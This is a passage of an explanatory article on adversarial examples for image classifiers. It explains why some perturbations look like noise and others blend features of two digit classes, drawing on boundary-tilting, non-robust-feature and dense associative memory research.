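# Adversarial examples that blend features of several classes

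## Adversarial examples and the two ways they can look

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, mislabels it. The best-known examples are pictures. With most neural networks, the alteration looks like faint grain, and a person sees the same object in the original and altered pictures. With some classifiers, the alteration has a recognizable shape, such as a pale 9 drawn over a handwritten 4, and a viewer can see why the label changed.

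The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. The source class is the class of the original image, and the target class is the class towards which the alteration pushes the model. A noise-like perturbation looks like speckle to people and has no visible features of the class that the model now predicts. A class-blending example is an altered image in which people can see features of both the source class and another class.

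### Pictures as lists of numbers

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a list of brightness values. Many early experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each digit is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so it is stored as 784 numbers. *THE MNIST DATABASE* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 60,000 digits for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. Census Bureau employees wrote half of them, and high-school students wrote the rest. The brightness values are whole numbers from 0 (blank paper) to 255 (full ink), which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

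Such a list also specifies a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, so changing the picture moves the point.

Two collections of photographs also matter. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per picture. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made it the standard test of object recognition. Most experiments use a version with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of nearly 200,000 numbers.

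### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. Networks commonly turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which the textbook notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) define as the exponential of each score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If a digit classifier gives a picture a score of 5 for "4", 3 for "9", and 0 for each of the other eight digits, softmax gives about 84% for "4" and 11% for "9". People call the top probability the model's confidence, though it may not match how often the model is right.

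Some pictures between those a classifier labels "4" and those it labels "9" get equal scores for the two classes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of all inputs whose scores for those classes are equal. Here, "decision boundary" means only the part where the two tied scores are also higher than all the others, because the label flips between the two classes only there. On MNIST, it is a 783-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional input space. The classifier gives a picture on the boundary between 4 and 9 the same score for both digits, but a person might not find it equally like both.

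To reach the boundary from a given 4, an attacker needs to know which way to change the pixels. The attacker could raise one pixel slightly, record how much the score for "9" rises relative to the score for "4", restore the pixel, and repeat this for all 784 pixels. The resulting 784 slopes, some positive and some negative, form the input gradient, which is the direction in pixel space in which the difference between the two scores rises fastest. (Software computes the same numbers in one backward pass through the network.) Because the gradient has one value per pixel, it can be displayed as a 28 by 28 image. For some classifiers this image looks like static, and for others it looks like pieces of a digit.

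### How large is a change?

An attack with no limit on its changes could simply replace the 4 with a 9. Researchers therefore choose a measure of the perturbation's size, called a norm, and set a budget, the largest size they allow. The two most common norms are L2 and L-infinity. The L2 norm is the perturbation's overall length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, its L2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and its L-infinity size is 0.4.

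The choice of norm affects what a perturbation can look like. A short pencil stroke that darkens six pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.7 each has an L2 size of √(6 × 0.49), or about 1.71. A speckle that changes all 784 pixels by 0.061, some up and some down, has about the same L2 size, since √784 × 0.061 = 28 × 0.061 ≈ 1.71. Under L-infinity, the stroke measures 0.7 and the speckle 0.061. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 would rule out the stroke at that darkness but allow a speckle almost five times as strong.

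### Searching within the budget

Projected gradient descent is the usual search method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it at a random point close to the original picture. The program computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's probability for the correct class falls. It then moves every pixel a small fixed step up or down, whichever raises the loss. If a pixel is now further from its original value than the budget allows, or outside the valid range of brightness, the program clips it back to the limit. It then repeats the process from the new point. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label raises the target class's score instead. With an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself,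 and the clip shortens the whole perturbation if it is too long.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. Those steps could change a pixel by as much as 0.4, so clipping was needed to keep the change within 0.3. On CIFAR-10, their budget was 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, with steps of 2. They also used this search in adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from the worst perturbations the attack can find within the budget. A classifier counts as robust if its labels mostly stay the same under the strongest known attacks within a stated budget, so a claim of robustness means little without the budget's norm and size.

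The program follows the classifier's gradients to change the image. The procedure doesn't specify what the perturbation should look like, and the program has no picture of a 9 to copy. Any speckle or stroke that appears therefore comes from the classifier, within the limits the budget sets.

### Perturbations without visible meaning

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an earlier, cruder version of the search in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They chose a wrong label and looked for the perturbation of smallest L2 size that produced it while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They couldn't solve this problem exactly, so they used an approximate optimiser, which succeeded on every picture they tried with every network they studied. In one test, they altered randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a network for ImageNet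 photographs, had labelled correctly, and it then labelled them all "ostrich". The changes were so faint that the paper printed them at ten times their real strength.

In their digit experiments, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, or an L2 size of roughly 1.7, was enough to reduce a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise some sixteen times as large left the digits barely readable to people, yet the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. So the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size, and a random direction is almost never a harmful one. Many of the adversarial examples also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely different digit images, so it is hard to attribute them to the quirks of one training run.

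Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began their explanation with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. If each pixel changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the score. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the total rise is ε × m × n. For 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.1, the score rises by 7.84. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.28. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

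That reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full budget along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent repeats it in small steps. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the single-step method on a linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error to 99%. The perturbation was the same blotchy pattern for every picture, apart from its sign. They judged, without testing viewers, that people would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s. This is a clear example of the noise-like look, in which a pattern strongly affects the classifier but has no recognizable meaning to a viewer.

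It is less clear how far this arithmetic applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly around an input and found it false. The network's response bent more often along the attack's direction than along random ones. This counts against the strict version of the explanation, but the weaker claim, that many tiny changes can add up when they all push the same way, does not require a perfectly linear response.

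Models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples despite a great deal of work on defences. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes the problem as far from solved.

### Fooling images

An attack can also start from random pixels instead of an existing picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used artificial evolution, repeatedly mutating the pixels and keeping whichever version the network labelled with the highest confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced pictures for all ten digits that looked like static to people but that an MNIST network labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. Pictures that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence are called fooling images.

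ImageNet was harder, and pixel-by-pixel evolution reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, even after 20,000 generations. A second method, which produced regular patterns, did much better, and its pictures had some features of the classes they were assigned. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Someone who knew the label could often guess what had triggered it, but nobody would have named the object unprompted. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that evolution needed to produce only the features that distinguish a class, not the whole object.

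Goodfellow and colleagues thought evolutionary search was more complicated than necessary for making fooling images. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to an ordinary MNIST network, and it gave some digit a probability above one half in 98% of cases, with an average confidence of about 93%. Fooling images are useful for studying blends because they have no underlying original picture, so whatever a viewer can or cannot recognise in them comes only from the search and the classifier.

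### One 4, two alterations

Most readers tell a handwritten 4 with an open top from a 9 by the gap between the 4's two upper strokes.

In the noise-like case, the perturbation spreads over the whole image. The background turns slightly grainy and the strokes become a little uneven, but the gap at the top of the 4 stays open. A reader still sees a 4, while the classifier labels it a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues added increasing amounts of one such perturbation to an image of a 4, and the classifier mislabeled it over a wide range of amounts.

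In the class-blending case, the change is concentrated where the two digits differ. A grey stroke starts to bridge the gap, so the 4 looks as if it is turning into a 9. This stroke can have the same L2 size as the speckle, as in the six-pixel example above, so size alone cannot explain why the two changes look different. The dataset cannot explain it either. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) got speckle from some associative memories trained on MNIST and a faint second digit from others.

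Some papers use the word "semantic" for images that carry visible meaning. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) instead uses it for photographs with shifted colours, such as a ship in the wrong hue. The change is large and easy to see, but these images are not class blends because the object stays the same and no second class appears.

The correct label is harder to settle for the half-closed 4 than for the speckled one. If the stroke closes the gap completely, a classifier that answers "9" is correct. Even human readers may disagree about the pictures between an open 4 and a closed 9.

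This contrast raises three questions. Which properties of a classifier determine whether the same search produces speckle or a stroke? What can we infer from the altered image's appearance about where the decision boundary runs and how close it lies to ordinary images? And what do people see in such images when someone tests this instead of relying on a researcher's judgment?

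## Why the slope of the decision boundary sets the look of a perturbation

An attack follows the classifier's gradients, so the gradient should predict how the altered picture looks. A short calculation gives the exact relationship for the smallest change that reaches the boundary.

### The shortest step

Take a picture x that a classifier labels "4", and let F(x) be its score for "4" minus its score for "9". F is positive at x and zero on the boundary. Write ∇F for its input gradient. Where the gradient stays constant the boundary is flat, and a change δ to the picture shifts F by the sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by that pixel's slope:

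F(x + δ) = F(x) + ∇F · δ

Many different changes bring this to zero. Each consists of a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the change longer without affecting F, so the shortest change leaves it out and is simply a multiple of the gradient. Solving for the multiple gives

δ = −F(x) ∇F / ‖∇F‖²

where ‖∇F‖ is the gradient's L2 length. The length of the step, which is also the distance from the picture to the boundary, is F(x) / ‖∇F‖.

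The perturbation is the gradient with its sign reversed and its contrast scaled up or down. If the slopes are large only at the pixels where a 4 and a 9 differ, the perturbation consists of strokes. Researchers call such a gradient perceptually aligned because people can recognise the target class in it. If large slopes are scattered over the whole picture, the perturbation is speckle. Scattered slopes also lengthen the gradient, which brings the boundary closer, so the perturbation is faint as well as meaningless to the eye.

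Because F is the difference between two scores, the step removes whatever raises the score for "4" and adds whatever raises the score for "9". Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the resulting image the projected image. A step twice as long produces what they call the mirror image, where the score difference is −F(x), so the classifier favours "9" as strongly as it favoured "4" before.

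Under norms other than L2, the best perturbation differs from the gradient in predictable ways. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives the best small step for a family of norms. Under L2, the step follows the gradient. Under L-infinity, it is the fast gradient sign step, which changes pixels with weak slopes as much as those with steep ones. Under L1, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the entire change goes into the pixel with the steepest slope. The formula is approximate for real networks because their decision boundaries curve.

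### Two templates and 684 idle pixels

Suppose all the 4s in a dataset are identical, and so are all the 9s. The two pictures agree in 684 of their 784 pixels. Of the other 100, 40 have full ink only in the 4 and 60 have full ink only in the 9, so the L2 distance between the pictures is √100 = 10.

A simple classifier F adds up the ink in the 40 pixels inked only in the 4, subtracts the ink in the 60 inked only in the 9, and adds 10 to balance the two classes. F is 40 + 10 = 50 for the 4 and −60 + 10 = −50 for the 9. Its slope is 1 or −1 on these 100 pixels and zero elsewhere, so the gradient's length is 10 and the boundary lies 50/10 = 5 from each template, halfway between them. The shortest path from the 4 to the boundary changes each of the 100 pixels by 50/100 = 0.5. Wherever the digits differ, the 4's strokes fade to half ink and the 9's darken to half ink. Doubling the change reflects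 the 4 across the boundary and produces the 9 template exactly.

If we now give each of the 684 idle pixels a weight of 3 or −3, and measure each of them from its usual value, a pixel at its usual value adds nothing to the score. Every training picture therefore keeps its score and label. But the gradient's squared length is now 100 + 684 × 9 = 6,256, so its length is about 79, and the boundary has moved to within 50/79 ≈ 0.63 of the 4.

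| | Weights on the 100 digit pixels only | Weights of ±3 added on the other 684 |
|---|---|---|
| F for the two templates | 50 and −50 | 50 and −50 |
| Gradient length (L2) | 10 | about 79 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 5 | about 0.63 |
| Change in each digit pixel | 0.5 | about 0.008 |
| Change in each other pixel | 0 | about 0.024 |

The second boundary image looks like a 4 with very faint speckle. About 98% of the change in F comes from pixels that don't distinguish the two digits. Even the mirror image, which the classifier labels a 9 with full confidence, still looks like a 4, with speckle of 0.048.

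The calculation assumes that the idle pixels can get lighter or darker. On real MNIST digits a blank pixel can only darken, so an attacker can use only about half of the added weights, and the distance is roughly 0.89 instead of 0.63. The picture still looks like a speckled 4. The two classifiers agree on all ordinary digits, so comparing their accuracy on those digits cannot distinguish them.

### Boundary tilting

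Tanay and Griffin worked out this mechanism in general and called it boundary tilting. Pictures of digits fill only a small part of the 784-dimensional space. The boundary has to separate the classes inside that part, but outside it the boundary can tilt until it almost lies along the data. Every picture is then on the correct side but very close to the boundary.

Tanay and Griffin measured the boundary's tilt as an angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average picture is closer. In the two-template example, the added weights turn the gradient about 83 degrees away from the line that joins the templates. The tilt does little harm even if the pictures vary slightly along the tilting direction. When Tanay and Griffin tilted the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along a direction with a millionth of the variance of the useful one, only 0.2% of the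 pictures changed label.

Linear classifiers need not have adversarial examples at all. One experiment showed this with pictures whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training pictures, learned weights that were near zero on the left half and even on the right. Projecting a picture onto the boundary turned its right half grey, and reflecting it across the boundary produced a genuine member of the other class. When 5% of the training pictures were replaced with pure noise, the boundary tilted by about 3 degrees if the SVM was allowed to misclassify some pictures. If it had to classify every picture correctly, the boundary tilted by about 87 degrees, and the perturbations were fine-grained and barely visible.

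The same thing happened with real digits. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs to tell 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights. With the strongest penalty, the weights looked like one average digit subtracted from the other and were about 4 degrees from the nearest-centroid direction. As they relaxed the penalty, the weights first became smooth blotches and then something like random noise, about 83 degrees from that direction. Error on new digits was lowest at a middle setting, so the classifier with the most digit-like weights was not the most accurate. The SVMs with the noisiest weights fitted their training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones.

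These results also bear on the blotchy pattern with which Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a linear model of 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin noticed that it closely resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, which would make it a blurry blend rather than speckle. They did not test this with viewers either. They also enlarged the digits to 200 by 200 pixels, over fifty times as many pixels as before, and the change needed to fool an SVM stayed at about 0.16 per pixel. More pixels let an attacker add up more small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, but they also raise the original picture's score in the same proportion.

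The worked example exaggerates in one respect, since Tanay and Griffin's SVMs never tilted along directions in which the digits did not vary at all. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its training pictures, so a pixel that is always blank gets no weight. A neural network starts from random weights, and training never corrects a weight on an input that is always zero, which may be why networks do worse here. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) trained networks to separate two concentric circles of points. They placed the same circles in spaces with up to 500 dimensions, where every point had the value zero in each added dimension. The networks became steadily easier to fool as dimensions were added, even though the added dimensions held no information.

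Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that deep networks have speckled adversarial examples for a similar reason, a curved version of tilting caused by overfitting, but they had no way to test this. They found that a penalty on large weights stops working once the classifier no longer operates on raw pixels. After a common rescaling that magnifies the directions in which the data vary least, a perturbation with an L2 size of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change an SVM's label. The 2019 paper *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* extends the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

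### Speckle that predicts the class

According to the tilting account, speckle is useless to the classifier. A rival account holds that speckle is real evidence that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays clearly above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

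The two-template example would have such a feature if the idle pixels followed a fixed speckle pattern that was reversed in every 9. The pattern would put some of these pixels 0.01 above their usual values and the others 0.01 below. Nobody could see it, but a classifier could use it to identify every new digit correctly, and an attacker could reverse it by changing each idle pixel by 0.02.

A direction can be both a non-robust feature and a direction of tilt. Suppose each pixel independently follows a bell curve around its class average. The most accurate linear classifier then weights each pixel by the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance. A digit pixel whose averages differ by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. A background pixel whose averages differ by 0.0012, with a standard deviation of 0.01, gets 0.0012/0.0001 = 12. The background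 pixel gets three times the weight, as in the worked example, but here the ratio comes from the most accurate linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a similar bell-curve model and also found that an ordinary classifier's gradient can point well away from the line joining the class averages.

We therefore cannot tell from the speckle's appearance whether it carries evidence about the class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by relabelling training pictures. For each picture, they chose a target class, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then gave it that class's label. A dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog to a person, so the whole training set appears mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. If the perturbations contained nothing typical of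 cats, the new network could not learn to recognise cats from them.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. When each picture's target class was random, the new network labelled 62.0% of the test photographs correctly. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, got 74.5% on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Visible features could have raised both figures, since even a small perturbation may strengthen them slightly, as Park and colleagues point out. In a stricter version of the experiment, the target for each class is the next class in a fixed order, so visible shapes point to the wrong answer. Crawford and colleagues still got 33.4%.

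Ilyas and colleagues also used networks to rebuild the training pictures. They adjusted an unrelated photograph until a network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen training picture. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the starting photograph. In Crawford and colleagues' version, pictures rebuilt with an adversarially trained network resembled the chosen class. A network given ordinary training on these pictures kept 42.2% accuracy under changes of up to 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. Under changes of up to 8, the accuracy of the network trained on rebuilt pictures fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

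Crawford and colleagues then rebuilt the pictures again, using the network trained on the recognisable set. The results once more looked like their starting photographs. Although the training set was full of visible class features, the network's own features were invisible again. The look of a perturbation depends on how a classifier processes pictures as well as on what the pictures contain.

### How much of the speckle do networks share?

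The relabelling result proves that some perturbations carry evidence about the class, but others may not, as Ilyas and colleagues note in a footnote. Crawford and colleagues set out to measure the proportion of each kind. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. A perturbation that uses features of the data should affect all five networks, while one that exploits a flaw peculiar to the attacked network should not affect the other four. They compared the four networks' average probabilities for a picture before and after the attack, and divided the difference by the typical difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A result of 1 means the attack shifts the four networks' probabilities as much as a complete change of class would, and a result near 0 means it hardly shifts them.

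On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at a budget of 3, 14.5% at 5, and 0.2% at 8, which is the usual budget for that dataset. Very small perturbations mostly exploit quirks of one network. At the usual budget, nearly all successful perturbations change features that other networks also use.

Two further checks support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues made perturbations that fooled one network but not the other four, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. Accuracy fell to 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, which is about chance. In the second check, only 3.9% of the pictures altered this way kept the wrong label after small random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts, compared with 95.1% for ordinary attacks.

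This evidence favours non-robust features at the budgets that most experiments use. It does not rule out tilting, because a tilt that every network shares would count as a shared feature on this measure. But the unshared cases do not fit Tanay and Griffin's account well, because Crawford and colleagues found them in sharp, narrow dips of the loss, which a flat, tilted boundary does not have. The measure also assumes that networks with different starting weights learn much the same features, and Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some designs and datasets.

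Another possible source of speckle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with many others, so the features interfere with each other. Suppose that a network's direction for "closed loop at the top" overlaps by 0.05 with the directions of 200 unrelated features. An attacker who changes each of the 200 by 0.1, up or down to match the sign of its overlap, raises the loop reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real loop would. The altered picture would contain faint traces of 200 unrelated patterns and no loop, and people would see clutter.

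In this explanation, many small changes add up as before, but across features inside the network instead of pixels. If it is right, speckle can arise without overfitting or faint class evidence in the photographs. Comparing networks' outputs can't confirm or exclude it, because networks of the same design may pack their features in similar ways. Testing it would require changing how tightly a network packs its features and checking whether the perturbations change too.

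### Early blends

All these explanations of speckle suggest that penalizing the gradient's length would help avoid it. In the two-template example, the weights on the idle pixels make the gradient almost eight times longer without affecting the training scores, so the penalty would remove them. Among the linear classifiers that keep F at 50 and −50, the one with the shortest gradient has weights proportional to the difference between the templates, and its boundary image is the half-and-half blend.

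Lyu and colleagues proposed such a penalty in 2015. They also published what may be among the first pictures of class blending, using a network they describe only as a sigmoid network trained on MNIST. A single gradient step with an L2 size of 1 left the digits looking unchanged. When they enlarged the same perturbations tenfold, a 2 lost its bottom right corner and became a 7, a 3 gained strokes and became an 8, and a 6 lost one part and gained another to become a 5. An L2 size of 10 is large for MNIST, as large as the distance between the two templates above, so the enlarged pictures show the direction of the perturbations but not what a small attack looks like.

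Lyu and colleagues base their explanation on how softmax combines the class scores. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the ten scores. Each wrong class is weighted by its probability, and the correct class by its probability minus 1. If a network assigns an image of a 2 probabilities of 60% for "2" and 39% for "7", the weights are −0.40 and 0.39, and the other eight total only 0.01. The adversarial step then erases the 2 and draws the 7 about equally, provided that each score's gradient looks like its own class, which Lyu and colleagues assumed but did not prove.

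They also measured how regularisation affects a softmax classifier without hidden layers. With a weak penalty, the smallest perturbation that changed a label averaged 0.27. With a penalty ten thousand times stronger, it averaged 1.27, but the error rate on unaltered digits rose from 6.0% to 8.9%.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers produce blends without any penalty. They store the training pictures and give a new picture the label of the closest one. Near the boundary between a stored 4, called a, and a stored 9, called b, the natural score difference is F(x) = ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖². The squared terms in x cancel, so the gradient is 2(a − b), twice the difference between the two stored pictures. A pixel with the same value in both has zero slope, so the boundary does not tilt along it. With one stored picture per class, the nearest-neighbour classifier is the two-template classifier with every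 weight doubled.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked such a classifier on MNIST. Their program repeatedly found the stored digits closest to the current picture, then moved the picture away from those of the correct class and towards the others. The altered digits began to look like members of the target class. The researchers thought most people would call one altered 0 an 8, but an adversarially trained network still labelled it "0" with 91% confidence. The evidence is four printed examples and the researchers' judgment, but the pictures look as the formula predicts.

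### Class features inside the noise

Averaging perturbations over many networks makes the division between noise and blends less sharp. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that the speckle from an ordinary network contains recognisable shapes, hidden by noise that differs from network to network. Averaging should then cancel the noise and leave the shapes. With 270 independent networks, the noise shrinks by a factor of √270, or about 16, so a common pattern with a tenth of the noise's original strength would be about 1.6 times as strong as the remaining noise.

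Menn and colleagues attacked 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, using 270 ordinary networks. For each network, they used ten copies of the photograph with slightly different random noise added, then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations per photograph. The attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label would do. The researchers reversed the sign of each averaged perturbation, adjusted its brightness and contrast for display, and asked people which of the 20 classes it showed. Twelve people judged each quarter of the set. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scorer in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

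The correct answer in this test was the source class, so people who named a shark were looking at the negative of the shark in the original photograph. Menn and colleagues call this masking, because the perturbation lowers the contrast of the object already in the image. Adding features of a new class, which they call generation, was rare in these untargeted attacks, and the formula for the shortest step suggests why. The attacks on all 270 networks subtract evidence for the same source class, but each can move towards a different wrong class, so the added features tend to cancel in the average.

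The averaged perturbations were also strong attacks. Menn and colleagues set every pixel change to 0.02 and tested the perturbations on three networks that had not been used to make them. Accuracy fell from around 80% to between 10.5% and 16.5%. Perturbations made from a single network lowered it only to between 58.5% and 67.5%. The recognisable region caused most of the drop. When the researchers kept only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, average accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. With only the part outside the outline, which covered more of the picture, accuracy stayed at 60.6% or above.

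The test with people included no single-network perturbations for comparison. That comparison was made with a network, VGG-16, which recognised 56.0% of the averaged perturbations and 5.5% of the single ones, the latter being close to guessing. The average is also close to what an attack on all 270 networks together would produce. The recognisable shape therefore reflects the group's decision boundary much more than any one network's, and a single ImageNet network's perturbation still looks like noise.

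The shapes were easier to find on MNIST, where perturbations from a single network already had recognisable features. A test network classified 17% to 46% of these perturbations as the source digit, depending on the attack. Averaging over 100 networks also brought out shapes of other digits, such as a blurred 4 in the perturbation of a 1.

To look for added features in photographs, Menn and colleagues chose target classes close to the source. A Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur, bolder stripes and orange eyes, and a hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. Pairs such as car and snake gave no clear result. They attributed this to the many ways of turning one into the other, which differ between networks and blur when averaged. They showed examples of these targeted results but did not test viewers on them.

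Added features also appear when one perturbation must work on many pictures. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues searched for a single perturbation, with an L2 size of at most 10, that would push 256 random ImageNet photographs towards one target class. They stopped once the network gave that class an average probability of at least 0.8. At intervals, they strengthened the parts of the perturbation to which the network's deeper layers responded most and removed the rest. The perturbations computed on an ordinary VGG-16 showed shapes that suited their targets, such as nails or centipedes, although none of the 256 photographs came from the target class. Three other network designs gave similar results.

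Here the averaging is over photographs, so details that help with only one of them cancel out. A nail shape can't come from the source class, because the 256 photographs share no source class. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, a longer version of the work, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) made perturbations that cause a network to classify one whole class as another, such as ostriches as German shepherds, while limiting the effect on other classes. These perturbations also had regular patterns that the researchers linked to the target class. In both papers the evidence is visual, and the filtering step helps make the shapes clear.

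Jalwana and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks are much better aligned with human vision than the speckle in their perturbations suggests. Menn and colleagues went further, proposing that recognisable features partly explain why networks can learn from relabelled pictures. Park and colleagues' measurements are evidence against a large role for these features. They compared ordinary perturbations, each made for one picture, with shared perturbations, each made to work on many pictures. The shared ones looked more like the target class, and the patches that best fooled the network were also the easiest for people to identify. But when they ran the relabelling experiment, the new network reached only 23.2% with shared perturbations, compared with 74.5% with ordinary ones.

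In a further series, accuracy fell as more pictures shared a perturbation, from 57.1% with two pictures to 34.3% with sixteen and 19.1% with 256. Park and colleagues averaged over pictures and Menn and colleagues over networks, so their results may differ in detail. Still, making a perturbation easier for people to read removed most of what another network could learn from it. An ordinary network's speckle seems to contain a faint drawing of the classes involved, but most of its predictive content is in the part that people cannot read.

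## Associative memories whose boundary images look like two digits at once

An ordinary network's perturbation is speckle with a faint drawing hidden in it, but in one family of digit classifiers the drawing is the main part. Krotov and Hopfield trained four models of this design on MNIST, with an exponent n set to 2, 3, 20 or 30. When they altered a digit until it reached the decision boundary, the result for n = 2 and n = 3 was a speckled copy of the original. For n = 30, it was an image containing two digits.

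### Completing a picture with its label

The design comes from associative memory, a type of network that stores patterns and restores damaged ones. In the classic version, the Hopfield network, every unit has the value +1 or −1, and each stored pattern is a local minimum of an energy function. The network starts from the damaged pattern and flips one unit at a time, whenever a flip lowers the energy, until no flip lowers it further. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stored 18 random patterns in a network of 400 units and flipped 28% of the units in one pattern, which the network then restored completely.

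The energy depends on the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern, which is the sum of the products of their values, unit by unit. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, raised each overlap to a power n with the rectified power function

F_n(x) = xⁿ if x ≥ 0, and 0 if x < 0

The energy is minus the sum of F_n over all stored patterns. With n = 2 and no cut-off at zero, this is the classic network, which can store only about 0.14 random patterns per unit before neighbouring energy valleys merge. A higher power makes each valley steeper and narrower, so more valleys fit. In a simulation with 100 units and 2,000 random patterns, networks with n = 2 and n = 3 could not recover the patterns. With n = 5 or more, all 10,000 random starting states ended at a stored pattern. Krotov and Hopfield called these networks dense associative memories.

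To classify digits, they joined the 784 pixels of a picture and ten label units, one per digit, into a single pattern. A test picture supplies the pixels, and the network fills in the labels. All ten label units start at −1, and the network updates each of them once. The output for class α is

Y_α = tanh[ β Σ_μ ( F_n(a_μ + b_μ) − F_n(a_μ − b_μ) ) ]

The sum runs over 2,000 memories. b_μ is memory μ's weight for label α, and a_μ is its overlap with the picture minus its weights for the other nine labels. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and β sets how sharply the output switches. The two F_n terms compare the energy with label α on and off. Y_α is positive if turning the label on lowers the energy. The class with the highest output is the model's answer.

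Training starts from 2,000 random memories and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce errors on the training digits. This procedure doesn't require the memories to look like digits.

### Why n = 2 is a ReLU network

For n = 2, the difference in the update rule is (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab when a + b and a − b are both positive, and zero when both are negative. A memory's contribution is therefore proportional to its overlap when the overlap is clearly positive, and zero when it is clearly negative. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function in modern networks, behaves the same way.

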